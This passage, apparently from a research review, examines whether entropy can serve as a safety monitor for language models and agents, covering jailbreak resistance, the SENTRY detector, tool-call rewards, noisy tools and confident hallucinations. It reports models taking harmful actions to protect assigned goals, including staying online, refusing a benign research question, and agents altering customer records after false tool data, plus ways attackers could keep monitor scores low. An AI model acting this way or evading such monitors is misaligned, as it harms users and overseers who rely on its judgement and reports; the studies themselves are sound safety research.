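If refusals have lower entropy than harmful answers, then training a model to lower its entropy should make it refuse more often. Shen and colleagues tested this with a method they call Safety Instincts Reinforcement Learning. The reward for response o_i is its mean token entropy with the sign reversed:

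r_i = −H̄(o_i | q)

Nobody labels the prompts or judges the responses. For each prompt, the model writes four responses, and the method compares each reward with the others in its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes responses with a positive A_i more likely and those with a negative A_i less likely, while a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. Suppose two of the four responses are refusals with entropies of 0.4 and 0.5, and two are harmful answers with entropies of 1.1 and 1.2. The refusals have A_i values of about +1.13 and +0.85, and the harmful answers have values of about −0.85 and −1.13. The model therefore learns to refuse, even though the reward has no term for refusal.

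Training used about 15,000 prompts and 30 update steps. The next table gives the percentage of attacks each model resisted, averaged over 20 kinds of jailbreak. The table includes direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method that needs pairs of better and worse responses.

| Model | Before training | After DPO | After the entropy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.3 | 98.2 | 99.1 |
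| Llama-3.2-3B | 95.6 | 98.1 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.7 | 97.5 | 98.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.8 | 96.0 | 99.9 |

Attacks that adapt to the trained model succeeded somewhat more often. The Llama models still resisted every attempt by an adaptive attack based on random search, but the Qwen models resisted only 71% to 89% of attempts.

Shen and colleagues also reversed the reward to favour high entropy. Resistance fell from 84.3% to 72.1% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 84.7% to 76.3% in Qwen2.5-3B, while random rewards changed it by less than one point. This is better evidence than the difference in averages because they changed the training objective and then measured safety. However, some of the loss may be general damage to the models, since the reversed reward also cut Qwen2.5-3B's score on a mathematics benchmark from 66.3% to 56.2%.

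*Beyond SFT* (2025) compared several safety-trained versions of reasoning models on AttaQ, a set of unsafe prompts. The version trained with reinforcement learning had the lowest average entropy at reflection words such as "wait" and "but". That fits the rehearsal account, but reinforcement learning often lowers entropy on all kinds of text, so the result may have little to do with safety.

### Whether the difference is only one of style

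Refusals are short and formulaic, so a sentence such as "I can't help with that" would have low entropy whether or not the model had any tendency to avoid harm. A page of instructions leaves more choices open at every step. Averaging over tokens removes the direct effect of length but not this difference in wording. Shen and colleagues do not match responses for length or wording, or report the entropy of long, helpful answers to ordinary questions. If those answers also averaged about 1.1, high entropy would be a sign of less formulaic writing rather than of danger.

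The scoring raises a similar worry, because one of their measures counts a response as a refusal if it opens with a listed phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", and training on low entropy makes stock phrases more common. But they also had other language models judge the responses, and these ranked the defences in much the same order. The increase in refusals is therefore real, whatever explains the entropy difference.

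It is unclear how many harmless requests the trained models refuse. Their scores on reasoning, coding and conversation benchmarks mostly held up, but none of those benchmarks is built from harmless requests that sound dangerous. Shen and colleagues say they stopped training at 30 steps because the models occasionally refused benign questions when trained for longer. In one experiment with a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model, resistance reached 99.7%, but the score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell by 5.6 points.

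One of Shen and colleagues' examples shows how hard the line is to draw. In an attack prompt, the user claims to be a researcher writing a sociology paper on bribery in university admissions and asks for a theoretical explanation of how it works. The original model gives a general account, while the trained model declines in one sentence and offers other help. They present this refusal as a success.

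The reward's effect also depends heavily on how the model behaves before training. Suppose all four responses to a prompt are harmful, with entropies of 0.40, 0.41, 0.42 and 0.43. Dividing by the group's standard deviation turns these small differences into values of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so training strengthens the most confident harmful answer as strongly as it did the refusals in the earlier example. Shen and colleagues tested the reward only on four models that already resisted more than 80% of attacks. They did not test it on a model that confidently complies, and nothing in the formula suggests that such a model would become safer.

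### Detecting jailbreaks from ten tokens

A detector built on the same idea gives some of the missing comparisons, because it was tested on harmless questions as well. In *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026) present SENTRY, which watches the first ten tokens of a model's response. The model always writes its most likely token. A keyword search first sets aside responses that contain a stock refusal. For the rest, SENTRY computes

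score = Σ_i −ln p(x_i) · w_i

Here p(x_i) is the probability of the token the model wrote. The weight w_i reflects how much the meaning of the sentence changes without that token, measured by the similarity of word vectors. The weights add up to one.

Rubenbauer and colleagues call this score entropy, but it is a weighted average of the chosen tokens' surprisal. The most likely token's surprisal can never exceed the entropy of the distribution. A high score therefore implies high entropy, though a low score doesn't guarantee low entropy.

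SENTRY raises an alarm when the score exceeds the 75th percentile of scores on harmless prompts, so an operator can set the threshold without seeing an attack. The main test used 50 harmless questions, 50 plainly harmful requests, and the same requests wrapped in a jailbreak. The first three numeric columns give average scores over the middle half of the responses. Precision is the share of alarms raised by real attacks, and recall is the share of successful attacks that raised an alarm.

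| Model | Harmless | Harmful | Jailbreak | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.22 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.98 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 8B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
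| Vicuna 13B | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.33 |

These results weaken the objection about length. Every response is ten tokens long, and jailbroken answers still score well above the others in six of the seven models. For Llama 3 8B, Rubenbauer and colleagues also tried a limit of 250 tokens and got almost the same averages, with 0.13 for harmless questions, 0.11 for harmful requests and 0.45 for jailbreaks. Long, helpful answers therefore did not score noticeably higher than refusals, at least on this measure.

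The wording of the attacks is harder to rule out as an explanation. Most of the jailbreaks scattered random colour names and numbers through the prompt, told the model to reply in a "cipher code", and banned words such as "cannot" and "unfortunately". A model might be unsure how to begin its answer to any prompt like that. The test did not include harmless questions wrapped in the same jailbreak, which would have shown whether the score depends on harmful content or on odd wording. In the distilled DeepSeek model, the lower and upper quartiles of the jailbreak scores are both 0.81, which suggests that many responses opened with the same ten tokens regardless of the request.

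By the keyword count, Vicuna complied with 86% of the harmful requests without a jailbreak and Mistral with 62%, yet their scores were close to those for harmless questions. Vicuna's jailbroken answers scored lower than its harmless ones. The count is unreliable for these two models because they lack a standard refusal phrase, but Rubenbauer and colleagues had predicted the pattern. They expect uncertainty to rise only where an answer goes against a model's safety training, and they say that SENTRY works poorly on models with little of that training. Low entropy would then mark whatever behaviour the model has learned, which is safe only if the model was trained to behave safely.

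SENTRY would raise many false alarms in practice, because its threshold is set so that about a quarter of harmless prompts exceed it. If 10 of every 1,000 requests were jailbreaks and SENTRY caught them all, it would also flag nearly 250 harmless requests, and only about 4% of its alarms would be real. On the harmless prompts in XSTest, a dataset of safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, Rubenbauer and colleagues report a recall of 0.7, which appears to mean that SENTRY flagged about 30% of them. They recommend it only as an additional defence for models that already have safety training, and note that an attacker who knows about it could write prompts that keep the score low.

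### Entropy after useful and poor tool calls

The argument about competence rests on a different kind of rehearsal. A useful tool reply removes possibilities, so the reasoning that follows it should be more certain than the reasoning before. Li and colleagues tested this with ΔH, their measure of the change in entropy across a tool call. They fine-tuned two models on examples of tool use and ran them on mathematics problems, questions that need several searches, and longer web research. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each call had been useful. The averages, in nats, were:

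| Model and type of call | Mathematics | Search | Deep search | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, useful | −0.037 | −0.014 | −0.023 | −0.025 |
| Qwen3-8B, poor | +0.018 | +0.038 | +0.003 | +0.019 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, useful | −0.041 | +0.001 | −0.030 | −0.024 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, poor | −0.001 | +0.033 | +0.002 | +0.011 |

The average change in entropy (ΔH) is lower after useful calls than after poor ones in all six comparisons, but its sign is less consistent. In Llama's search tasks, entropy rose very slightly even after useful calls, and in its mathematics tasks it fell very slightly after poor ones. The changes are also small, and without the spread around each average, we cannot tell how often the sign of ΔH would classify a single call correctly. When entropy did fall, the size of the fall relative to the starting level was a weak guide to whether the call was useful. It was 16%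 larger after useful calls than after poor ones in Qwen and 7% larger in Llama.

The judging method may exaggerate the relation. GPT-4o-mini, the judge, was given the call, the tool's reply and the agent's next piece of reasoning, whose entropy is used to calculate ΔH. If that reasoning was fluent and decisive, the judge may have been more likely to rate the tool's reply as useful. Giving the judge only the question, the call and the reply would avoid this problem.

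Li and colleagues then used falling entropy as a reward, in a method called Tool-enhanced Entropy-guided Policy Optimization (TEPO). It comes in two versions:

Sparse reward = F1 · m / n

Dense reward for one call = F1 · (1 + α · I)

F1 measures how well the final answer matches the correct one, n is the number of tool calls, and m is the number followed by a fall in entropy. In the dense version, I is 1 if entropy fell after that call and 0 otherwise, and α sets the size of the bonus. In the sparse version, an agent that makes no calls receives F1 as its reward. Both versions multiply by F1, so a confident run with a wholly wrong answer gets no reward. The reward in *Safety Instincts* has no such check on the answer.

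On five reasoning benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 42.4% accuracy with the dense reward and 38.9% with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the standard method that rewards only the final answer. Most of that gain came from two mathematics competitions with 30 problems each, and on one of the three search benchmarks the dense reward did slightly worse than GRPO. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 39.0% with the dense reward and 36.4% with GRPO.

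The sparse reward mainly reduced the number of tool calls. Li and colleagues' headline figure is a 72% reduction from the average of their baselines, but the reduction compared with GRPO was 17% to 18%, at similar accuracy. Part of this reduction may be unrelated to entropy, because an agent can raise m / n just by making fewer calls.

Training on the signal also made entropy fall more after poor calls. In deep-search tasks with Qwen3-8B, the average change after these calls was −0.003 nats before this training and −0.041 after training with the sparse reward, a larger fall than useful calls had produced in the original model (−0.025). Useful calls still lowered entropy more in the trained agent, by 0.067 nats, so comparing calls kept some value. But a rule that treats any fall as a good sign would have performed badly, since the judge rated only 16% of the sparse-trained agent's calls as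 useful.

### Where failed runs go wrong

If competent steps have low entropy, mistakes should cluster where entropy is high. In *FlashREINFORCE*, which presents a method for training agents, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) marked the passages that had caused failures in runs of Qwen3.5-4B on command-line tasks. Of these passages, 72% lay above the 80th percentile of entropy for their run, compared with 20% of random passages of the same length. About 46% lay above the 90th percentile.

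This is a strong concentration, and differences between models or tasks cannot explain it, because Hu and colleagues ranked tokens within each run. They don't state how many passages they marked, though, and the random passages are not an ideal comparison. They found that the highest-entropy tokens were mostly in the agent's reasoning, where errors of judgment are also likely to be, and seldom in the fixed syntax around it. Some of the concentration would therefore appear even if entropy had no connection with error. Random passages taken only from the reasoning would be a fairer comparison.

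The figure also gives only the chance that a failure had high entropy, which can be much higher than the chance that high entropy meant failure. In a run of 2,000 tokens, 400 lie above the 80th percentile by definition, and most of them are harmless even if one contains the fatal mistake. The other 28% of failures lay outside that top fifth, so a monitor looking for high entropy would miss them.

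Hu and colleagues used the finding to decide which tokens to penalise when a run fails. Sparing the 10% of tokens with the lowest entropy raised the best average accuracy of a tool-using Qwen2.5-7B from 37.0% to 39.4%. Penalising only the 20% with the highest entropy reduced accuracy to 32.2%, and the agent almost stopped calling tools. This drop may mean that some important errors were at lower-entropy tokens, but it could also have happened because the narrower penalty reduced the total weight of negative feedback.

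### Clean runs and noisy tools

In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked entropy through whole agent runs. They took existing benchmarks, including simulated customer-service tasks, and had a language model disturb either the user's messages or the tools' replies. User noise included vague and contradictory instructions, and tool noise included failed calls, missing data and false information. They tuned the disturbances to be as damaging as possible to OpenAI's o3 model while keeping each task solvable, then applied the same procedure to 24 models.

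Accuracy fell by an average of 20.8%. On one customer-service benchmark, GPT-5.2's success rate was 81% in clean runs, 72% with user noise and 61% with tool noise. Wang and colleagues then sampled 50 runs from six scenarios and plotted entropy at each step. In clean runs, entropy declined as the agent worked towards a solution. With user noise, it started much higher. With tool noise, it was relatively high from the middle of the run to the end.

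Mou and colleagues plotted a steady fall in entropy for an agent under attack. Entropy also falls steadily in clean runs, where nobody is attacking the agent and its tools work properly, so the fall alone cannot be a sign of danger. Comparing clean runs with noisy ones supports the link between low entropy and competence, since the conditions that raised entropy also lowered success.

Wang and colleagues compare conditions, not successful and failed runs within a condition, and they describe the evidence as correlational. It therefore does not show that low-entropy runs are the successful ones. Corrupted text could raise entropy and independently cause the task to fail. It would be useful to check whether lower-entropy runs succeeded more often than higher-entropy runs with the same tool noise.

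In another experiment, Wang and colleagues found that noise did the most damage when it arrived in the middle of a run. They suggest that the agent is uncertain early on and reasons cautiously, but by the middle it relies on its accumulated context and treats false information as reliable. Near the end, few choices remain for noise to affect. If this explanation is right, the falling entropy of a healthy run also makes the agent easier to mislead. They also observed that reasoning models often built elaborate justifications around corrupted data instead of discarding it.

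In *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) measured an agent's action entropy just after it received a bad tool reply. They replayed customer-service tasks with Qwen3-8B, replaced one tool reply, and computed the entropy over the agent's 17 possible next moves. Many cases had almost no entropy even with the original reply, so they concentrated on those above 0.01 nats. When an error message replaced the reply, entropy dropped below that level in 15 of 22 cases. When the error changed the agent's preferred move, at that point or later in the run, the agent usually chose to read the data again, which is a sensible response to a failed call.

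When a false order status replaced the true one, entropy dropped below 0.01 nats in 8 of 20 cases. The preferred move changed 15 times, never to a tool that would check the data and 9 times to a tool that would alter the customer's records.

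## The view that entropy cannot tell a sound decision from a harmful one

Xu and colleagues' replays suggest that entropy can fall whether a response is sensible or damaging. Some researchers argue that this is always possible, because entropy depends on how concentrated the probabilities are, not on which option they favour.

The argument starts from the formula. Entropy is a sum with one term per option, and each term depends only on that option's probability. If two options exchange probabilities, the sum stays the same. For an agent that will take a harmful action with probability p and otherwise refuse:

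H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) = H(1 − p)

An agent that is 98% likely to refuse and one that is 98% likely to do harm both have an entropy of about 0.10 nats. A rule that uses only entropy cannot distinguish them at any threshold.

Changes in entropy are just as ambiguous. Suppose one warning lowers the probability of harm from 95% to 50%, and a second then lowers it to 5%. Entropy rises from 0.20 nats to 0.69, then falls back to 0.20. Both warnings made the agent safer, but the first raised entropy and the second lowered it.

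This could explain why there is evidence for both earlier views. Mou and colleagues' agent carried out most of the planted attacks, so it was usually safer when it chose something other than its favoured action. The models that Shen and colleagues tested already resisted more than 80% of attacks, so departing from their favoured action usually led towards harm. Higher entropy went with a less settled choice in both cases, and whether that was good depended on what the model would otherwise have done.

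The formula shows only that a model can have the same entropy when it confidently makes a harmful decision as when it confidently refuses. How often models do either has to be measured.

### Goals that require harm

Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, studied what they call goal-harm conflicts, in which the model can preserve an assigned goal only by doing something harmful. They wrote 14 goals, from avoiding ten minutes offline to preventing a hundred deaths, and 18 harms, from leaking an internal meeting schedule to cancelling an emergency dispatch and leaving someone to die. They paired every goal with every harm and tested the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the resulting 252 conflicts.

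They wanted to know whether the probabilities of a one-letter answer predict what the model then does with a tool:

1. The prompt states the conflict in a few lines and labels the two options A and B. The gap between the two letters' logits, d = z_harm − z_refusal, gives the probability of the harmful answer, 1 / (1 + exp(−d)).
2. The software either samples a letter from the model or inserts one that the researchers have chosen.
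3. The model then has to make a single tool call. One tool carries out the harm and the other declines it.

By inserting an answer letter, researchers can see what the model does after a choice it would seldom make itself. Each conflict appeared in ten versions (five wordings, each with the options in both orders), and five responses to each version gave 12,600 tool calls. Jaipersaud and Creager estimate that the model acted harmfully about 98.1% of the time after an inserted harmful answer and about 3.4% of the time after an inserted refusal.

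They do not report entropies, but the two rates are enough to calculate the entropy of the choice between the tools. It is about 0.09 nats after the harmful answer and 0.15 after the refusal, out of a possible 0.69. These are action entropies from rates pooled over many prompts. Pooling cannot lower entropy, so the average for individual prompts cannot be higher than these figures. The model was therefore nearly certain in both conditions, although one almost always led to harm and the other almost never did. The small difference exists because the model followed harmful answers slightly more consistently than refusals, and it does not show which tool the model favoured.

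The probability of the harmful answer is far more informative. If w is that probability, the results fit a simple line:

probability of a harmful tool call ≈ 0.034 + 0.947 w

When w is 0.98, the line predicts harm 96% of the time, and when w is 0.02, it predicts harm 5% of the time. The entropy of the one-letter answer is about 0.10 nats in both cases. Calculating entropy discards information that the probability of the harmful option contains. With two options, also knowing which option is more likely would be enough to recover that information, but with more options it would not.

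The rate of harmful tool calls was near zero in 62 of the 252 conflicts and near one in 135, so action entropy was low in both groups. A monitor that treated low entropy as a sign of safety would have passed the 135 harmful cases and flagged mainly the other 55 conflicts, where the model was less consistent. Treating low entropy as a sign of danger would have raised false alarms on the 62.

Not all of the 135 are clearly bad decisions. Jaipersaud and Creager count an action as harmful if it carries out the listed harm, whatever the goal, but many people would leak a meeting schedule to save a hundred lives. Deciding whether a choice is sound requires judging the goal and the harm, in addition to knowing which option the model prefers.

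Adding a fictional scenario to 94 of the conflicts changed the model's preference a great deal while often leaving it just as certain. The fitted relation between the two logit gaps was

d_scenario = −7.53 + 1.10 · d_short

On this line, a gap of +4 in the short prompt becomes about −3.1 in the scenario. The probability of the harmful answer falls from 98% to 4%, but entropy only rises from 0.09 to 0.17 nats. Individual conflicts varied around the line, with a rank correlation of 0.69 between the two gaps, but the typical shift was large enough to turn a confident harmful answer into a confident refusal.

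The close match between answers and actions may not extend to ordinary agents. Jaipersaud and Creager tested one model and, in the main experiment, gave it only two tools. When the same 94 conflicts appeared in a simulated mailbox and the agent had to find the facts itself, 2.8% of runs ended in harm and 84% reached neither harm nor refusal. Entropy is even less informative with three outcomes, because swapping the shares of refusals and unresolved runs would leave the entropy over outcomes unchanged, although the agent would be behaving quite differently.

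Using the probability of harm instead is also difficult in practice, because someone has to identify the harmful option first. Jaipersaud and Creager wrote the options, so they knew which letter stood for harm. An operator watching an agent with dozens of tools doesn't know this in advance and needs a guardrail or some other judge to label the harmful actions. Entropy is attractive because anyone with the token probabilities can calculate it without judging what the agent is about to do.

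### Confidently wrong answers

Factual questions are a simpler test because researchers can compare each answer with a known correct one. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for hallucinations, meaning factually wrong answers, that a model gives with high certainty even though it can give the right answer. They call these cases CHOKE, for "Certain Hallucinations Overriding Known Evidence".

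To test whether the model knew an answer, they asked each question six times after three worked examples. One answer used the most likely tokens, and the other five were random samples. They counted the model as knowing the answer only if all six matched the reference. They then asked the same question in one of two other settings. In one, the prompt opened with a child asking for help with a school project. In the other, the prompt described two students who needed only a pass mark and contained deliberate spelling mistakes. If the model now answered wrongly, they recorded an error despite knowledge.

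The researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between the two most likely first tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, using equal numbers of both. Between 10% and 40% of the errors that models made despite knowing the right answer counted as certain under these thresholds.

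The threshold for "high certainty" can be fairly low. In one test of Mistral-7B, it was a first-token probability of 0.5, and about 20% of the errors exceeded it. A probability just above 0.5 leaves almost half for other tokens, so the entropy can be 0.69 nats or more. The result for the instruction-tuned version is more troubling, since about 20% of its errors had a first-token probability of 0.9 or higher.

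The confident errors were also fairly stable. For the base Llama model on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, 27% of the confident errors found in either setting appeared in both. Random sets of errors of the same size overlapped by less than 4%, so chance variation in certainty can't explain most of the overlap.

*HACK*, a follow-up by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), used more natural prompts and checked the test of knowledge. In one example, Mistral-7B correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, but placed it in the Pacific when the prompt asked for replies grounded in fact. To check that such errors differ from those caused by ignorance, the researchers steered the model's activations, as Rahn and colleagues had done with their bandit agents. They added a vector equal to the difference between the average activations for right answers and for errors. Steering supplies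 no outside facts, so it should help mainly where the model already has the answer.

On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13% to 21% of the errors despite knowledge and 5% to 7% of the errors on questions that the model had failed all six times. This difference supports the distinction between the two groups, but steering left most errors in both groups uncorrected, so it cannot confirm that the model knew the answer in any particular case.

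Of the errors that models made on questions they had shown they could answer, 9% to 43% had high certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. Across the prompt settings, the models erred on about 4% to 14% of these questions. If a model erred on 10% of them and a quarter of those errors were confident, it would be confidently wrong on 2.5% of the questions. A monitor that flags only high entropy would miss these confident errors, and even a low rate can matter for an agent that makes thousands of decisions.

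Simhi and colleagues left out questions that the model could not answer, though it may be confidently wrong on those too. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, did not exclude them. They had each model answer every question once by always choosing the most likely token and 15 times by random sampling, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same wrong thing. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama families, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of the total.

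Semantic entropy distinguished self-consistent errors from right answers about as well as guessing, with AUROCs of 0.36 to 0.54. This is nearly true by definition, because answers that all share a meaning have no semantic entropy. The result for token probabilities is better evidence, because Tan and colleagues did not use them to select the errors. Token probabilities had AUROCs of 0.46 to 0.63 on self-consistent errors, compared with 0.65 to 0.86 on inconsistent ones.

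Asking the model to think again may not help either. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) describes wrong answers that a model gives with high confidence and does not change when asked to reconsider.

### Refusals, facts and invented citations

Entropy can also be low whether a model is right to answer a question or right to decline it. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) tested four open models on 200 questions. Half the questions had known answers. The other half had none, because they concerned things like invented people, fictional diseases or future events, so a model could be correct only by declining to answer.

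Higher entropy was overall a useful sign of fabrication, with an AUROC of 0.757. But Mason and Anand point out that models trained to decline unanswerable questions do so with low entropy, so entropy cannot distinguish a trained "I don't know" from a well-remembered fact. They conclude that entropy will become less useful for detecting dishonesty as models become more honest.

This view is too strong if the purpose is to catch fabrications. An honest refusal and a correct fact are both acceptable, so it does little harm if a monitor treats them alike. The distinction matters more to an operator who wants to know whether the model answered at all, or whether it did what the user asked.

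Citations are a more serious problem because the relation reverses. Mason and Anand found that models wrote invented citations with lower entropy than real ones. They attribute this to the familiar pattern of a surname, "et al." and a year, which a model can fill in fluently. A real citation requires particular details that the model may recall less easily. A monitor that flags high entropy would therefore flag real citations more often than invented ones. Mason and Anand's remedy was to check whether the cited source exists.

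Tool calls may have the same weakness, although the experiment did not include them, since file paths and account numbers also follow familiar formats.

Mason and Anand argue that entropy is still hard to fake, because under standard training a model cannot adjust it separately from correctness. Results from reinforcement learning suggest that the link between entropy and correctness can weaken. When Li and colleagues rewarded an agent for lowering its entropy after tool calls, its entropy also began to fall further after poor calls.

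### The errors left after models admit doubt

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that as better training teaches models to say when they are unsure, most of the errors that remain will be confident ones. A model that says "I don't know" when its uncertainty is high avoids the errors that uncertainty scores detect best.

They tested this on trivia and other factual questions with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. For each question a model got wrong, they tried up to 30 paraphrases and several instructions and sampling settings. If any variant produced the right answer, they called the error a semantic illusion. If none did and the model never expressed doubt, they called it a confabulation.

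When the prompt asked only for an answer, 36% of the wrongly answered questions were confabulations. Inviting the model to say "I don't know" reduced this to 4%, because the model expressed doubt about most of the others at least once. Seven uncertainty-based detectors missed 34.2% of the original confabulations and 50.4% of those that remained.

The remaining confabulations were thus harder to detect, but they were few. Semantic illusions made up 64% of the wrongly answered questions, and the detectors missed about 36% of them with or without the extra instruction. The detectors varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points around the 50.4% average. They used several kinds of signal besides entropy.

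Kim and colleagues call a response "confident" if it doesn't express doubt in words, whatever its token probabilities. But a model can state something flatly while its next-token distribution is spread over many options. Their argument therefore applies to entropy only to the extent that models express doubt in the same cases where their entropy is high. That seems likely for a model trained well to admit ignorance, but the experiment doesn't show it.

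### Whether an imperfect signal can still rank risks

Entropy can still be useful without identifying the harmful option if, in practice, harmful or wrong outputs tend to have higher entropy than good ones. An operator who can check only some outputs would then find more problems by starting with the highest entropies than by choosing at random.

Studies of factual questions provide good evidence for this. In *Absurd World* (2026), which tests reasoning in deliberately altered versions of the real world, wrong answers from OpenAI and Google models often had higher average entropy than right ones. Mason and Anand simulated the effect of a limited number of checks, where checking a fabricated answer replaced it with a refusal. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

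| How the system chose which outputs to check | 10% checked | 20% checked | 30% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the response | 79.2 | 82.8 | 87.6 |
| Entropy | 81.7 | 86.7 | 90.2 |
| Entropy, with a lookup for citations | 81.1 | 87.7 | 91.8 |

Without checks, 75.8% of responses were correct. Checking a random 10% would remove about a tenth of the errors and raise accuracy to roughly 78%, so choosing which responses to check by entropy more than doubled the gain. Entropy also worked much better than the models' stated confidence, which tended to be higher when they were wrong. Its advantage over counting words was smaller, at 2.5 to 3.9 percentage points.

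Entropy may rank answers well overall and still be inadequate when an operator needs very few errors. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 30 wrong. Sixty answers have zero entropy, and six of those are wrong. The other 40 all have the same higher entropy, and 24 of them are wrong. The AUROC is a respectable 0.79, and accepting only the zero-entropy answers reduces the error rate from 30% to 10%. But no threshold can reduce it further, because those 60 answers all have the same entropy.

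Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, found this problem in practice. On trivia questions, semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.88 across four small open models. But many of Qwen3-4B's answers, both right and wrong, had almost no semantic entropy. With Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, the entropy-based scores could not bring the error rate down to 15% unless the system declined to answer nearly every question. Adding a classifier that predicted correctness from the model's internal activations made lower error rates possible, but the classifier needed labelled answers for training.

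Phillips and colleagues therefore recommend measuring whether a system delivers the error rate that its operator asks for. Their target calibration error does this:

TCE = average over targets α of |R(α) − α|

α is the operator's target error rate, and R(α) is the error rate on new questions among the answers the system accepts. The average covers targets from 5% to 30%. An AUROC does not guarantee a low error rate among the most confident answers, which are the ones a cautious operator would accept.

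These results concern wrong answers rather than the harmful actions that matter for safety. A ranking that works for trivia could fail for an agent that has confidently accepted an attacker's instruction. Mou et al. and Shen et al. expect harm at opposite ends of the entropy scale, so an operator would need to know in advance which end to check.

Better evidence would come from one agent's tool calls, each labelled safe or harmful. Researchers would use one set of tasks to decide whether high or low entropy signals harm and to set the threshold, then test both choices on other tasks, including some with new attacks. They would compare calls to the same tool, so that entropy could not succeed just by separating fixed syntax from free text, and they would report how many harmful calls were caught with a given number of checks. The most useful comparison would be with a guardrail's estimate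 of the probability of harm. If adding entropy to that estimate caught more harmful calls with the same number of checks, entropy would be worth using even though it cannot identify the harmful option by itself.

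## Whether to measure entropy over tokens, actions or meanings

Anyone running that comparison would first have to choose which entropy to calculate. An agent's output mixes fixed syntax, free prose and a few tokens that determine what happens, and mean token entropy weights every token equally. The main alternatives are action entropy, which covers only the agent's choice of what to do next, and semantic entropy, which covers the meanings of several sampled outputs. Both have blind spots too, and many operators cannot get the probabilities needed to compute them exactly.

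### One decisive token among many

Take the earlier 20-token tool call, with 19 formatting tokens at 0.01 nats each, and suppose it transfers money to one of two equally likely customers, so that the token naming the recipient has 0.69 nats. The mean is

(19 × 0.01 + 0.69) / 20 = 0.044 nats

If the model had been certain of one customer, the mean would have been about 0.010 nats. A 50/50 split over who gets the money therefore raises the mean by only 0.034 nats. In a 200-token call with the same single choice, the mean is 0.013 nats, so the split barely affects it.

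Averaging distorts the comparison less when calls have the same length and similar formatting. The undecided 20-token call still has more than four times the mean entropy of the settled one, so ranking by the mean would order them correctly. The ranking can be wrong when lengths differ. A 20-token call at 0.015 nats throughout, with no real choice in it, ranks above the 200-token call that contains the coin flip.

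Free prose causes the opposite problem, because harmless choices of wording raise entropy. If a 20-token sentence of reasoning has five places where either of two synonyms would do, its mean entropy is 0.18 nats, about four times that of the undecided transfer, even though the choice of synonyms has no consequences. If the agent writes 100 tokens like this before the 20-token transfer, the mean over the whole step is 0.158 nats with the recipient undecided and 0.152 with the recipient settled. A curve of mean entropy per step can therefore rise or fall because the agent wrote more or less prose.

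Real tool calls are about as lopsided as the example. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) studied eight open models with up to 12 billion parameters. In function calling, the usual interface for tool use, the model receives a list of functions and writes a structured call to one or more of them. The average token in these calls had a probability of 0.97, compared with 0.71 when the same models answered general-knowledge questions. They found that a call typically has fewer than five uncertain tokens, which include those associated with any error.

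They also converted the average log-probability of a call's tokens into a confidence score. The score was badly overconfident, since the typical token had a probability of 0.97 while fewer than 90% of the calls were correct. Formatting tokens are nearly always right, so they raise the average but are only weak evidence that the call is correct.

### Entropy over the agent's next action

Action entropy removes the wording altogether. Rahn and colleagues estimated it for their bandit agents by sampling 25 responses and counting the choices. Xu and colleagues, who replayed customer-service tasks from a simulated shop, instead calculated it from the model's own probabilities. The agent's 17 possible actions are 16 tool calls and a reply to the customer, and the calculation has three steps:

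1. The next-token distribution gives the probability that the model will begin a tool call.
2. The probabilities of the tool names that could follow divide this share among the 16 tools.
3. The rest of the probability goes to replying.

The action entropy is then

H(π) = −Σ_j π_j log π_j, for j = 1 to 17

where π_j is the probability of action j. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of calling a tool, and would then look up an order with probability 0.8 or cancel it with probability 0.2. The three actions have probabilities of 0.72, 0.18 and 0.10, and the entropy is 0.78 nats. The maximum for 17 actions is 2.83.

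Reading the probabilities directly accounts for rare actions that counting samples can miss. If an agent has a 2% chance of taking an unusual action, ten samples will all miss it about 82% of the time. The estimated entropy is then zero, while the true value is 0.10 nats.

To see how the agent reacts to bad information, Xu and colleagues replaced the result of an order lookup. Of the 114 retail tasks in the τ²-bench benchmark, 53 had a suitable lookup followed by at least one more action. For each of these tasks, they compared the agent's next-action probabilities after the true result with those after a bad result. The bad result could be an error message, a record with a false order status, or a record with a payment-method identifier that did not belong to the customer. Everything before the lookup was identical, so any difference came from the result.

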